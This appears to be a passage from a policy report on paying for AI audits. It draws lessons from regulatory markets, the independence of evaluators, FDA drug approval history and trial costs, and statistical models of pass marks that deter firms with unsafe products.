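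**Public auditors** have no client to lose, but they are expensive. The staff of 200 estimated earlier would cost $80 million a year, more than three times as much as the pool above, though they could do more than ten audits. A government may also want lenient results if it hopes its own companies will lead the industry, or if it has already bought the system. Like the PCAOB, public auditors depend on a budget that politicians can cut.

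The best choice for frontier developers is probably to combine assignment by a regulator, a levy and repeat checks, because this comes closest to the package that worked in Gujarat. This would require a law, but until there is one, developers could agree to disclose every auditor they approach and let an outside body review the auditors' files.

### Regulatory markets

Some researchers want to keep competition between private auditors but direct it towards finding faults. In the regulatory market that Clark and Hadfield proposed for AI in 2019, a government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of them. These regulators would have more power than ordinary auditors, and might be able to fine a company or take away its licence. Supporters hope the regulators would compete to invent better ways of detecting danger, which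 a government might be slow to do itself.

Competition could also push regulators towards leniency, so it matters a great deal how the government rewards them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two kinds of reward in a mathematical model. A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant incentive" pays unless the government finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

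In the model, regulators first decide whether to invest in good detection methods. AI companies see this decision and then choose how careful to be as they race to bring a new capability to market. Skipping precautions makes a company faster but risks a disaster. When a regulator catches an unsafe company, the company has to slow down.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why bounties can fail. A thorough regulator spends $1 million more than a lax one, and the government offers each a payment of $3 million. Companies behave safely under a thorough regulator and unsafely under a lax one, which catches nobody. The example assumes for now that the government discovers every unsafe company the regulator misses.

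| How the government pays | Thorough regulator's profit | Lax regulator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million to everyone | $2 million | $3 million |
| $3 million for a catch | −$1 million | $0 |
| $3 million unless the regulator misses unsafe behaviour | $2 million | $0 |

A bounty pays a regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour, so a thorough regulator that deters such behaviour finds nothing to catch and goes unpaid. With a flat payment, a lax regulator makes more profit because it spends less. Only the vigilant incentive makes a thorough regulator better off than a lax one.

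In practice, the government will not discover every miss. If it discovers a share *q* of them, the lax regulator expects to make 3(1 − *q*) million dollars, so being thorough pays only if *q* is more than one-third. A payment of $10 million would reduce the necessary share to a tenth, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous rewards can lead to overregulation, slowing companies down even when the risks are low. The government therefore needs its own way to find misses, and Bova and colleagues stress that it must keep a strong capacity to monitor the market. In Gujarat, the repeat measurements were used to find misses. Something similar would be essential for AI failures that rarely come to light by themselves.

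Bova and colleagues also find that, under uncertainty about the risks, regulatory markets balance safety against overregulation much better than direct government regulation. This result offers limited reassurance because the model matches companies with regulators, which leaves out the danger that companies will shop for a lenient one. The model also has 50 companies and 50 regulators, many more than frontier AI has today. The comparison between bounties and vigilant incentives is more useful because its basic logic also applies to a single auditor.

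### How today's evaluators are funded

The organisations that now examine AI systems have different sources of funding. AISI is part of the UK government, the contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, and METR accepts free tokens but no money from frontier developers.

Even METR's arrangement has not settled the argument about independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety-testing groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also objected to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

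Most complaints about METR concern its staff's personal and professional ties to AI companies. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating its models.

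A personal connection does not show that an investigator was lenient, and METR openly criticized Anthropic in November. But outsiders have to take some of METR's findings on trust, so even the appearance of a conflict can make a report less useful to them. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would help with this problem, but they would also temporarily keep some of the few qualified people out of auditing.

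An evaluator that refuses a developer's money is still not fully independent, because it needs the developer's permission for inside access, as METR did at Anthropic. If it hopes to be invited back, it has a reason to be tactful, whoever pays its staff. Changing who pays would therefore do more good if auditors also had a right of access that the developer could not withdraw.

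## How drug regulation makes expensive trials worth paying for

A drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the company's records and accepted its evidence that the medicine is safe and works. This rule, an example of pre-market approval, gives companies a reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on a single trial. Congress took more than half a century to adopt it, after trying two weaker laws.

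### The laws of 1906, 1938 and 1962

In 1900, heavily advertised remedies called "patent medicines", which often had inert ingredients, made up 72 percent of US drug sales, according to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*. In 1905 the American Medical Association (AMA) tried a voluntary solution. It began charging manufacturers a fee to evaluate their drugs, and only drugs with its seal could advertise in its journal. But the AMA's experts had no money for clinical trials and no authority to require them, so they relied heavily on their own opinions. After the AMA dropped the seal in 1955, its advertising revenue rose sharply.

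The first federal law, in 1906, punished false statements about a drug's ingredients but required no testing. In a 1911 case about a product sold as a cancer cure, the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false promises of a cure. Congress then banned such promises, but only if the seller intended to defraud.

Banbar, a remedy containing milk sugar and a herb, showed how little this helped. Some diabetics took it instead of insulin. When the FDA seized it in the 1930s, the seller presented thank-you letters from customers. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes, which makes Banbar an especially clear example of a product whose quality buyers cannot judge. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

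In 1937 a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it untested, killing more than 100 people. The FDA could act only because the company had mislabeled the product as an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. The next year, Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not respond within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

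This law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a drug was safe before selling it, but the evidence was often poor. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later described much of it as "a bunch of testimonials". A company would give samples to a local doctor, who would write back that eight patients had tried the drug and all had done fine. Many companies seem to have submitted the cheapest evidence the FDA would accept.

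The third law followed the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in more than 40 countries, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it because the company had little clinical evidence and almost none on long-term toxicity. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that the company had meanwhile distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 Americans and that the FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects in the US.

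The 1962 law required companies to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended approval by default, so a company had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug. Junod points out that the law's standard of proof, "substantial evidence", was not especially demanding. A last-minute compromise gave it strength by requiring the evidence to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. Congress left experts to define those words, and in 1970 the FDA ruled out studies with no comparison group.

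### What the review of older drugs found

The 1962 law also required the FDA to find out whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked. Thirty panels of six experts reviewed about 3,400 products with 16,000 approved uses. They found only 12 percent of the drugs effective for everything the manufacturers claimed. By 1984, after companies had submitted more data and fought many of the decisions, the FDA had judged about a third of the drugs ineffective. FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* gives similar figures from the FDA, with about 2,225 of the 3,400 products effective for at least one use.

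Some of the drugs that failed may have been unproven rather than useless, because the manufacturer had to supply the evidence and might have chosen to give up an old product rather than pay for a trial. Two-thirds of the drugs did work for something, even though the law had not required proof. Doctors and competition had some value as a filter, but they had let through a great many false claims, some of which had survived for more than 20 years.

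### How a company gets a drug approved

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first human trial. An ethics board must also approve the plan. Human trials usually have three phases:

| Stage | Purpose | Participants | Usual length | Chance of eventual approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | See what doses people tolerate | Up to about 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | 14% |
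| Phase 2 | Look for benefits and side effects at different doses | Up to a few hundred patients | Several months to two years | 35% |
| Phase 3 | Confirm the benefits and risks | Up to several thousand patients | One to four years | 59% |
| FDA review | Decide whether the evidence is good enough | None | About a year | 83% |

The last column gives the chance for a drug that has reached that stage. Other estimates are lower. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* puts the chance for a drug entering human trials below 10 percent.

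Pivotal trials provide the main evidence that a drug is effective. In a typical one, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a comparison group, which gets a placebo or an existing treatment. Ideally, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug.

The company has to say in advance what it will measure and how it will analyse the results, and it registers the trial on a public website. Otherwise it could measure 20 outcomes and report the best one. If the outcomes were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of looking good by luck, a useless drug would have a 64 percent chance of at least one apparent success.

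When the trials are over, the company applies for approval. It submits data on individual patients as well as averages, so the FDA's statisticians can redo the analysis. FDA inspectors visit some of the clinics to compare the data with patients' records, and inspect factories. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), factory problems are a leading reason the FDA turns down applications, even when the trial results are strong. The FDA may ask a committee of outside experts for advice, but makes the decision itself.

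### Why it matters that the company does not judge the result

A drug company pays for its own trials and chooses the contractors that run them. This resembles an audit paid for by the company being audited, but the contractors only produce evidence. The FDA decides what that evidence proves and whether the drug passes. An AI auditor, by contrast, usually does the testing and also states the conclusion.

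A lenient contractor is therefore less useful to a drug company than a lenient auditor is to an AI developer. The contractor can run a sloppy trial, but the FDA may reject it. Trying several contractors until one gets a good result doesn't work well either, because the company has to tell the FDA about all its trials, and one success among five would look like luck.

If the FDA turns down the company's application, the company also cannot take it to another US agency, whereas New York's drivers could choose a lenient emissions garage.

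Contractors may still cheat to please a client. In June 2026, the FDA warned companies about outside testing facilities that had falsified drug data, according to *This Week at FDA* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work on regulation. Separating payment from judgement would be of little use if the FDA saw only a contractor's summary, so the FDA needs the underlying data and the right to inspect.

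The FDA also collects fees from the companies whose drugs it reviews. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, plus an annual program fee of $416,857. By law, application fees provide 20 percent of the revenue from these two fees and program fees provide the other 80 percent, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The FDA therefore depends much more on the industry as a whole than on any one application.

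The fees could still give companies some influence over the FDA. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) objects that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees, which could give them leverage. Congress also has to renew the fees periodically, and the current law expires in September 2027. RAPS's *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* reports growing concern about outside influence on the FDA's decisions but says that measuring this influence is complex.

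### What the trials cost

According to *From Signal to Certainty*, the median pivotal trial for drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016 cost about $19 million, and half of the trials cost between $12 million and $33 million. These figures are estimates of what each trial should have cost, based on commercial software for pricing trial contracts rather than companies' accounts.

Drug trials vary widely in cost. A four-patient trial for a rare inherited disease cost about $2 million. A trial that compared a new heart-failure drug with an existing one cost about $347 million, because it needed thousands of patients to show a difference in deaths and hospital stays. Better evidence generally costs more. Trials with no comparison group averaged $13.5 million, while those that compared the new drug with an existing one averaged $49 million.

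Estimates of the total research cost per approved drug are much higher and more disputed. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) uses figures for 106 drugs from ten companies. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) combines public and proprietary data. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) calculates what companies spend for each month a patient is in a trial, then applies that figure to 38 drugs approved in 2019.

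| Estimate | Average used | The drug itself | Plus failed drugs | Plus failed drugs and cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulcahy and colleagues | Median | $150 million | – | $708 million |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | Mean | $369 million | – | $1.31 billion |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Mean | $173 million | $516 million | $879 million |
| DiMasi and colleagues | Mean | – | $1.40 billion | $2.56 billion |

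Securities filings for 63 drugs approved between 2009 and 2018 suggest a median of $985 million, including failures and the cost of capital.

The cost of capital is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. At the 10.5 percent a year that DiMasi and colleagues use, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $271 million. Public Citizen, a consumer campaign group, objects that $1.2 billion of their estimate is forgone returns, not money spent developing a drug. That is true, but an investor deciding whether to fund a drug still has to count those returns.

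A more serious problem with the estimate is that the companies' figures are confidential, so nobody else can check them. The ten companies were also large, and may have spent more on trials than smaller ones do. Mulcahy and colleagues use public spending data from 268 companies. Their median is a better guide to a typical drug than their mean, which a few very expensive drugs raise a great deal. Leaving out two of the 38 drugs lowers the mean from $1.31 billion to $950 million.

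Proving that a drug works costs much less than these totals. Two pivotal trials at the median cost, plus the application fee, come to about $43 million, or 6 percent of $708 million. Failed drugs account for most of the total. A company would lose money on failures even if the law required no trials, though it might discover them later or sell some of them anyway. For comparison with the cost of an AI audit, $19 million per trial is a fairer figure than $2.6 billion per drug.

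### What approval is worth

Approval can earn a company far more than the trials cost. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* reports 2024 sales of about $25 billion for the cancer drug pembrolizumab and $21.6 billion for medicines based on semaglutide, which treats diabetes and obesity. These are among the most successful drugs ever, but ordinary drugs can also earn a lot. *Association Between US Drug Price and Measures of Efficacy for Oncology Drugs* reports a median price of $196,000 a year for cancer drugs approved between 2015 and 2020.

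Companies can charge such prices partly because the law keeps competitors out for a time. A patent lasts 20 years from filing. Trials use up much of that time, but a company can get up to five years back. Separately from patents, US law generally protects a new chemical drug from generic copies for five years after approval, and a biologic (a drug made using living cells) for twelve.

A company would need a profit of about $196 million a year to recover the mean cost of $1.31 billion over ten years of protected sales, with the 8.1 percent annual return that Mulcahy and colleagues assume. A thousand patients would bring in that much revenue at the median price of a cancer drug, but the company would need more than that to cover manufacturing and marketing.

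A drug company can't sell a drug without an acceptable trial, so its customers don't need to recognise rigorous testing, as an AI developer's customers do. The extra profit from testing, *R* in the inequality *bH* + *R* > *C*, is therefore the entire profit from the drug.

The same rule would reverse the decision of the AI developer with a $100 million release, which bought the cheap check when it had a choice. If the law required the $2 million audit before sale, the developer would buy it, because it would make $98 million after paying for the audit and nothing if it couldn't sell.

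The developer would also pay $90 million for an audit that found faults that would have caused only $10 million of harm. Pre-market approval stops developers from buying too little testing, but it can make them buy too much. A regulator has to decide how much is enough, since the developer's willingness to pay no longer shows how much testing is worthwhile.

### The contract research industry

Before 1962, rigorous drug trials were scarce. Junod cites an expert's 1951 estimate that 45 percent of clinical trials had no comparison group. Louis Lasagna, a leading clinical pharmacologist, told a Senate hearing that properly controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". The FDA says many companies set up rigorous research programs for the first time after the 1962 law.

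Much of the work now goes to contract research organisations, firms that run trials for drug companies. They find clinics, recruit patients, check the data and analyse the results. The software behind the $19 million estimate draws on 2,000 of these firms' winning bids and on contracts with about 200,000 trial sites in 60 countries, which gives some idea of the industry's size. The drug companies that Mulcahy and colleagues studied spent about $130 billion on research in 2019, and their trials added up to nearly 15 million patient-months.

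These firms may soon have a larger role. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) proposes a pilot program in which a drug company would work with a qualified institution, such as a contract research organisation or a teaching hospital, to prepare its application for a first human trial.

The law was probably not the only cause of this growth. Research funding was rising quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, and statisticians had already developed the randomised trial. But before the law, a company that got by with a doctor's letter about eight patients had no need for a firm that could recruit thousands.

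This history is some reason for optimism about the shortage of AI auditors, since people will train for a job once the law guarantees demand for it. It also suggests that a new industry needs time. The FDA took eight years to define a well-controlled study in its regulations, and after 22 years it had almost finished its review of the older drugs. In the first years after 1962, companies got little guidance on what the FDA would accept until it rejected their applications.

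### Dietary supplements

Supplements such as vitamins, herbs and fish oil show what companies do when the law does not require trials. Since 1994, US law has let companies sell them without proving to the FDA that they work. Companies can claim on the label that a product "supports heart health" if they add that the FDA has not evaluated the claim, but they can't claim that it treats a disease.

Companies sell fish oil as a supplement and as a drug. A supplement maker can put it in a capsule and start selling. To sell a purified ingredient of fish oil as a drug that reduces the risk of heart attacks, Amarin ran a trial with more than 8,000 patients.

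Supplement makers do buy some voluntary certificates. The US Pharmacopeia, a nonprofit that sets standards for medicines, offers a mark showing that a product contains what the label says and does not have harmful levels of certain contaminants. This check is sound and useful, and it costs far less than a trial, but it does not show that the product works.

Supplement sellers also differ from drug companies in that nobody can patent ordinary vitamin D, so a company that paid $19 million to show that it prevented a disease would be helping every other seller. Akerlof described the same problem, in which rewards go to sellers as a group. Drug companies have both a legal duty to run trials and a temporary monopoly that helps pay for them, so comparing them with supplement sellers cannot show how much each contributes.

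### Did the 1962 law reduce innovation?

The best-known criticism of the 1962 law is that it kept useful drugs off the market. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated with a model that companies would have introduced 41 new drugs a year without it, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which is highly critical of the FDA. The actual average after 1962 was 16, compared with 40 before. The same source cites a 1981 study by Wiggins, which used data from a longer period and also found that regulation had raised costs and reduced the number of new drugs.

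But the law was meant to stop companies from selling drugs that didn't work, so some of the fall in new drugs was intended. If a third of the 40 drugs a year before 1962 were ineffective, as in the FDA's review, about 27 a year were useful. Even if all 16 of the later drugs worked, the number of useful new drugs still fell by about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent for all new drugs. This estimate is rough because the review covered many new versions and combinations of old drugs, which may have been worse than entirely new ones.

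Comparing the years before and after 1962 also can't show how much of the fall the law caused. Introductions of new drugs were declining in other countries too, which suggests there was another cause. Researchers may have run out of easy discoveries after the antibiotics of the 1940s and 1950s, and thalidomide might have made companies more cautious even without the law. Defenders of Peltzman's conclusion can reply that the American rules would have discouraged foreign companies as well, since they also wanted to sell in the US.

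Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market under the 1938 law, which required evidence of safety but not of effectiveness, so thalidomide is weaker evidence for the 1962 law than people often assume. Her decision is a good argument for having a regulator that can refuse approval. The case for requiring proof of effectiveness rests more on the review of older drugs, and on patients like the diabetics who took Banbar instead of insulin.

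### Delay

Slow approval can also cause deaths. If a drug would save 1,000 people a year, a 17-month delay leads to about 1,400 deaths. The people who die because of a delay are hard to identify, whereas the victims of a bad drug may appear on the news, so a regulator has reason to worry more about approving a bad drug than about delaying a good one.

The FDA reviews new drugs much faster than it used to. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reviews took more than 29 months on average in 1992, and 70 percent of new medicines were first approved in another country. The median review now takes 12 months for ordinary applications and 8 for priority ones, and about 70 percent of new medicines are first approved in the US. The Chamber, a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees drug companies pay the FDA, credits those fees for the improvement. Its comparison of an average with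 a median may exaggerate the improvement, but a change this large suggests that a shortage of reviewers, not the standard of proof, caused much of the earlier delay.

The FDA's staffing shortage may be returning. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the agency is still recovering from a mass departure of staff in 2025 and that drug companies are feeling the effects. When the law requires a regulator's approval, the regulator's staffing problems affect every company it regulates.

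Faster reviews can shorten the wait only partly, because trials take up most of it. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* found a median of 7.9 years from the start of human trials to approval. Companies now often need fewer trials than they once did. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that since 2017 approvals have most often relied on a single study, and said this raises concerns about the strength of the evidence.

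### The advantage of large companies

Large companies can more easily afford expensive trials, and they also seem to run them more cheaply. Mulcahy and colleagues found that an extra patient-month cost about $6,300 in the largest fifth of companies and $11,400 in the smallest fifth. In 2019, 20 companies accounted for 81 percent of all patient-months. The difference in cost may be partly because small companies study different diseases, but a company that runs many trials can also spread the cost of its staff and systems across them.

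The AI Now Institute, which generally sees the FDA as a useful model for AI, accepts that the FDA's rules have hindered competition. But they have not shut out new companies completely. The start-ups whose biologics took 7.9 years to get through trials and review won approval, after a median investment of $304 million including failures. A start-up can persuade investors to put in that much, and to wait years for a product that will probably fail, partly because approval brings a period of protected sales.

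## How strict a test must be to deter unsafe products

When the law requires a test before sale, companies with good products have a reason to pay for it. A company that knows its product is bad also has a reason to pay if it has a reasonable chance of passing by luck. A regulator has to consider such companies when choosing the pass mark.

*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) models this as a game. The regulator announces a pass mark and sticks to it. The company knows whether its product is good, which the regulator does not, and decides whether to pay for a test. Let *a* be the chance of a false pass, *C* the full cost of taking the test, and *R* the whole profit that a pass makes possible. A company with a bad product pays *C* whatever happens and gains *R* with probability *a*, so on average it gains *aR* − *C*. It takes the test if this is positive. To deter it,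 the regulator needs

*a* < *C*/*R*

Similarly, a $2 lottery ticket whose only prize is $100 is a bad buy unless the chance of winning is above 2 percent.

Regulators and scientists often accept a false-pass rate of 5 percent by convention. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) argues that such a strict standard is hard to justify if the only aim is to choose the better of two treatments, since one could pick whichever did better in the trial. The standard makes more sense as a deterrent, because anyone can think up thousands of useless products, and a regulator that gave each one a reasonable chance of passing would receive many of them.

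### The condition applied to drugs

The textbook *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) works through an example from *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024). A trial costs $10 million and passes 5 percent of ineffective drugs. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average from the same trial.

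Suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and the trial passes 80 percent of effective drugs and 5 percent of ineffective ones. If every company applies, the regulator approves one ineffective drug for every 0.8 effective ones, so 56 percent of approved drugs do not work. If the trial passed only 0.5 percent of ineffective drugs, submitting one would lose $5 million on average even if approval were worth $1 billion, so companies would stop submitting drugs they knew to be ineffective.

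Bates and colleagues also estimate what a company would gain by testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, if the final trials cost $50 million in total:

| Profit if approved | Two successful trials required (*a* = 0.06%) | One strong trial required (*a* = 0.5%) | One success in two trials required (*a* = 4.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | −$49 million | −$45 million | −$1 million |
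| $10 billion | −$44 million | $0 | $444 million |
| $100 billion | $13 million | $450 million | $4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another did not.

Tetenov's estimates, from the lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017), are more reassuring. Final trials cost $119 million on average and the average profit is $802 million, so any false-pass rate below about 15 percent is low enough to deter. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the limit is 2.7 percent. The profit figure is rough because Tetenov had to use average research spending per approved drug as a stand-in. The estimates differ mainly because Bates and colleagues consider cheaper trials and much more profitable drugs, which are the cases a regulator has most reason to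 worry about.

An article in The Cancer Letter criticises a similar calculation and adds the cost of earlier trials. If 400 ineffective drugs enter phase 2 and 360 fail there at $5 million each, a company spends $1.8 billion before it starts 40 phase 3 trials. Those trials cost another $880 million and produce one lucky approval, which would have to earn well over $2.5 billion to justify the spending. This would deter a company from planning the whole gamble, but not one that already owns a drug that passed phase 2 by luck. The article also notes that regulators look at much more than a single statistical result.

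### The $20,000 check and the $2 million audit

Suppose the law banned the release of an AI system without a pass. In the invented example used earlier, the release is worth $100 million, so a $20,000 check deters a developer with an unsafe system only if its false-pass rate is below 0.02 percent. For a $2 million audit, the limit is 2 percent. The limits change with the size of the prize:

| Value of a pass | Limit for a $20,000 check | Limit for a $2 million audit |
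|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2% | None, as the audit costs more than the pass is worth |
| $100 million | 0.02% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

If certification is voluntary, *R* is only the extra profit from a certificate. A certificate worth $1 million would attract few bluffers even if the $20,000 check had a false-pass rate of just under 2 percent.

*C* includes only money the developer has yet to spend. If a developer spent $50 million training a model before finding out that it is unsafe, that money doesn't count, because it is gone whether or not the developer takes the test. Subsidies weaken the deterrent. If an industry-wide levy paid for audits, a developer making an extra attempt would face only the staff time and delay, so the regulator would need a stricter pass mark or a penalty for failing.

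### Cheap tests that are hard to pass by luck

A low price does not have to mean a high false-pass rate. Suppose the auditor spends the whole fee on test runs at $10 each and fails the system if anything goes wrong in any of them. The $20,000 check then has 2,000 runs and the $2 million audit has 200,000. If the runs are independent, the chances of passing are:

| How often the system fails | Chance of passing the $20,000 check | Chance of passing the $2 million audit |
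|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 runs | 2 in a billion | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 runs | 82% | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 runs | 99.8% | 82% |

With $100 million at stake, the check deters any developer who knows that its system fails more than about once in 235 runs. It therefore screens very well for common faults, but it is useless against a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs, because a system with that fault is very likely to pass. The audit, by contrast, deters developers whose systems fail more than about once in 51,000 runs.

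An expensive audit can also do a poor job of screening out unsafe systems. If the auditor spends $2 million on interviews and paperwork and still passes one unsafe system in 20, the developer of an unsafe system gains $3 million on average by applying.

A regulator can also make a cheap test deter more by making failure costly. If a developer that fails loses a further amount *F*, the condition becomes

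*a* < (*C* + *F*)/(*R* + *F*)

A $5 million penalty raises the limit for the $20,000 check from 0.02 percent to 4.8 percent. The penalty could be a fine, a compulsory wait before the next attempt, or lost sales when the public learns that a developer failed. Publishing failures works only if developers cannot hide them. Bates and colleagues note that their calculations leave out lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation, so real companies may lose more from bluffing than the drug figures suggest.

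Developers of safe systems also pay penalties when those systems fail the test by mistake. If a safe system passes 95 percent of the time, a $5 million penalty costs its developer $250,000 on average. This is much less than a $2 million audit, though a small company might not survive paying the full penalty.

### Trying again

At a false-pass rate of 5 percent, an unsafe system that takes ten independent tests has a 40 percent chance of passing at least one. Ten attempts at the $20,000 check cost at most $200,000. A developer that kept trying until it passed would need 20 attempts on average, and would pay about $400,000 to get approval for a $100 million release.

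However, a test that deters a single attempt also deters repeated attempts, as Tetenov points out in his slides. A developer that retries until it passes needs 1/*a* attempts on average and pays an average of *C*/*a*. This is less than *R* only if *a* is greater than *C*/*R*, the same condition as for a single attempt.

The argument assumes that every attempt costs the same, but a second audit may be much cheaper because the auditor already knows the system and the developer has already collected the documents. Suppose a pass is worth $100 million to the developer, the first audit costs $2 million, each repeat costs $200,000, and the false-pass rate is 1 percent. A developer that tries only once loses $1 million on average. One that keeps trying until it passes pays about $22 million on average and gains $100 million. To deter it, the regulator has to keep the false-pass rate below 0.2 percent,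 which is the price of a repeat divided by the gain from passing.

Banning retries would be hard on safe developers that were unlucky the first time. Ramdas and Wang describe a fairer method that uses the same kind of betting as the adaptive audits described earlier. This time the auditor bets an imaginary $1 that the system is safe, and carries the money over from one round of tests to the next. If a bad first round leaves only 25 cents, the later rounds have to multiply it by 80 to reach $20, which corresponds to a false-pass rate of 5 percent. Nobody may discard a bad round, so a developer that tries again has to make up for its earlier failures.

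### Rewards that grow with the evidence

A pass-fail test rewards a product that barely passed as much as one with overwhelming evidence in its favour. Bates and colleagues suggest that a regulator could instead cap a company's profit and raise the cap as the evidence gets stronger. The cap must average no more than *C* for a bad product, so that its maker cannot expect to do better than break even, however large the market is.

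An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is bad. One example is a gambler's money in a fair betting game that starts with $1. Bates and colleagues prove that a system of caps deters every bluffer if and only if each cap is *C* multiplied by an e-value.

Ramdas and Wang give a simple formula for such a cap, *C*/(2√*P*), where *P* is the p-value, the chance that a bad product would do at least as well in the test. For a $2 million audit, the caps would be:

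| *P* | Cap on profit |
|---|---|
| 5% | $4.5 million |
| 1% | $10 million |
| 0.01% | $100 million |

Setting the cap at *C*/*P* instead would give a bad product an infinite average reward, because very small values of *P* would bring enormous prizes.

The theory also supports the ordinary pass-fail test. Suppose a company with a good product can choose from every valid system of caps, and cares only about its average profit. Bates and colleagues show that it will pick an all-or-nothing reward with a false-pass rate of exactly *C*/*R*. A regulator that offers this choice does not have to know *R*, because each company picks the pass mark that suits its own market.

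*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to tests that continue for as long as the company likes. In one version, the company earns a reward each time the evidence reaches a new milestone. A bad product has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever turning the imaginary $1 into $10, and at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning it into $1,000. If entry costs $2 million, a regulator could therefore allow $10 million of profit at the $10 milestone and another $1 billion at the $1,000 milestone. Each reward is worth at most $1 million on average to the maker of a bad product, so it cannot expect a profit no matter when it stops. The model leaves out the cost of each extra round of testing, which would make submitting a bad product even less attractive but might also deter companies with good products.

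For AI, milestones could be stages of release, in which a developer is allowed to serve 10,000 customers at first and more as evidence accumulates. This would work well for faults whose damage grows with use, such as bad financial advice. It would protect much less against a model that can help make a pathogen, because one customer could cause a disaster.

Continuous testing might also help after release. Chugg and colleagues cite work by Velasevic and colleagues on contracts that protect customers against AI providers secretly switching them to a worse model.

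### When a test is too strict

A developer with a safe system will also skip the test if its chance of passing, multiplied by the value of a pass, is less than the cost of the test. If safe systems pass 80 percent of the time, a $2 million audit pays off only if the release is worth more than $2.5 million.

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) examines this problem in a model where companies also choose the size of their trials. A company with a bad product picks the smallest trial allowed, because extra patients cost money and make a lucky result less likely. Hossain and colleagues show that companies with bad products stop applying once the pass mark reaches a critical level. Raising it beyond that level has no further benefit and can keep good products off the market.

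They then estimate the critical mark from public figures on drug costs and revenue. A false-pass rate of 5 percent is about right for drugs with typical revenue. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion over its lifetime, the critical rate is between 10 and 20 percent, so the usual 5 percent standard may discourage companies with effective but less profitable drugs. A regulator that wants to keep its pass mark could change the costs and rewards instead. Tetenov's example is the Orphan Drug Act, a US law meant to make trials cheaper and approval more valuable for drugs that treat rare diseases.

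Hossain and colleagues' estimates are probably too lenient for a company that discovers late that its drug is bad. They count research and development as part of the cost of applying, with a median fixed cost of about $650 million for cancer drugs, but the company will already have spent much of that money.

Hossain and colleagues also think an ineffective drug is unlikely to earn $25 billion, because doctors and regulators would notice that it didn't work. If so, the most profitable drugs need a less strict test than the simple formula implies. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) similarly finds that a regulator can use a looser pass mark when bad products earn less than good ones. This is less reassuring for AI, because an unsafe model may be just as useful to ordinary customers as a safe one. If it fails only rarely, it could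 earn almost as much for years.

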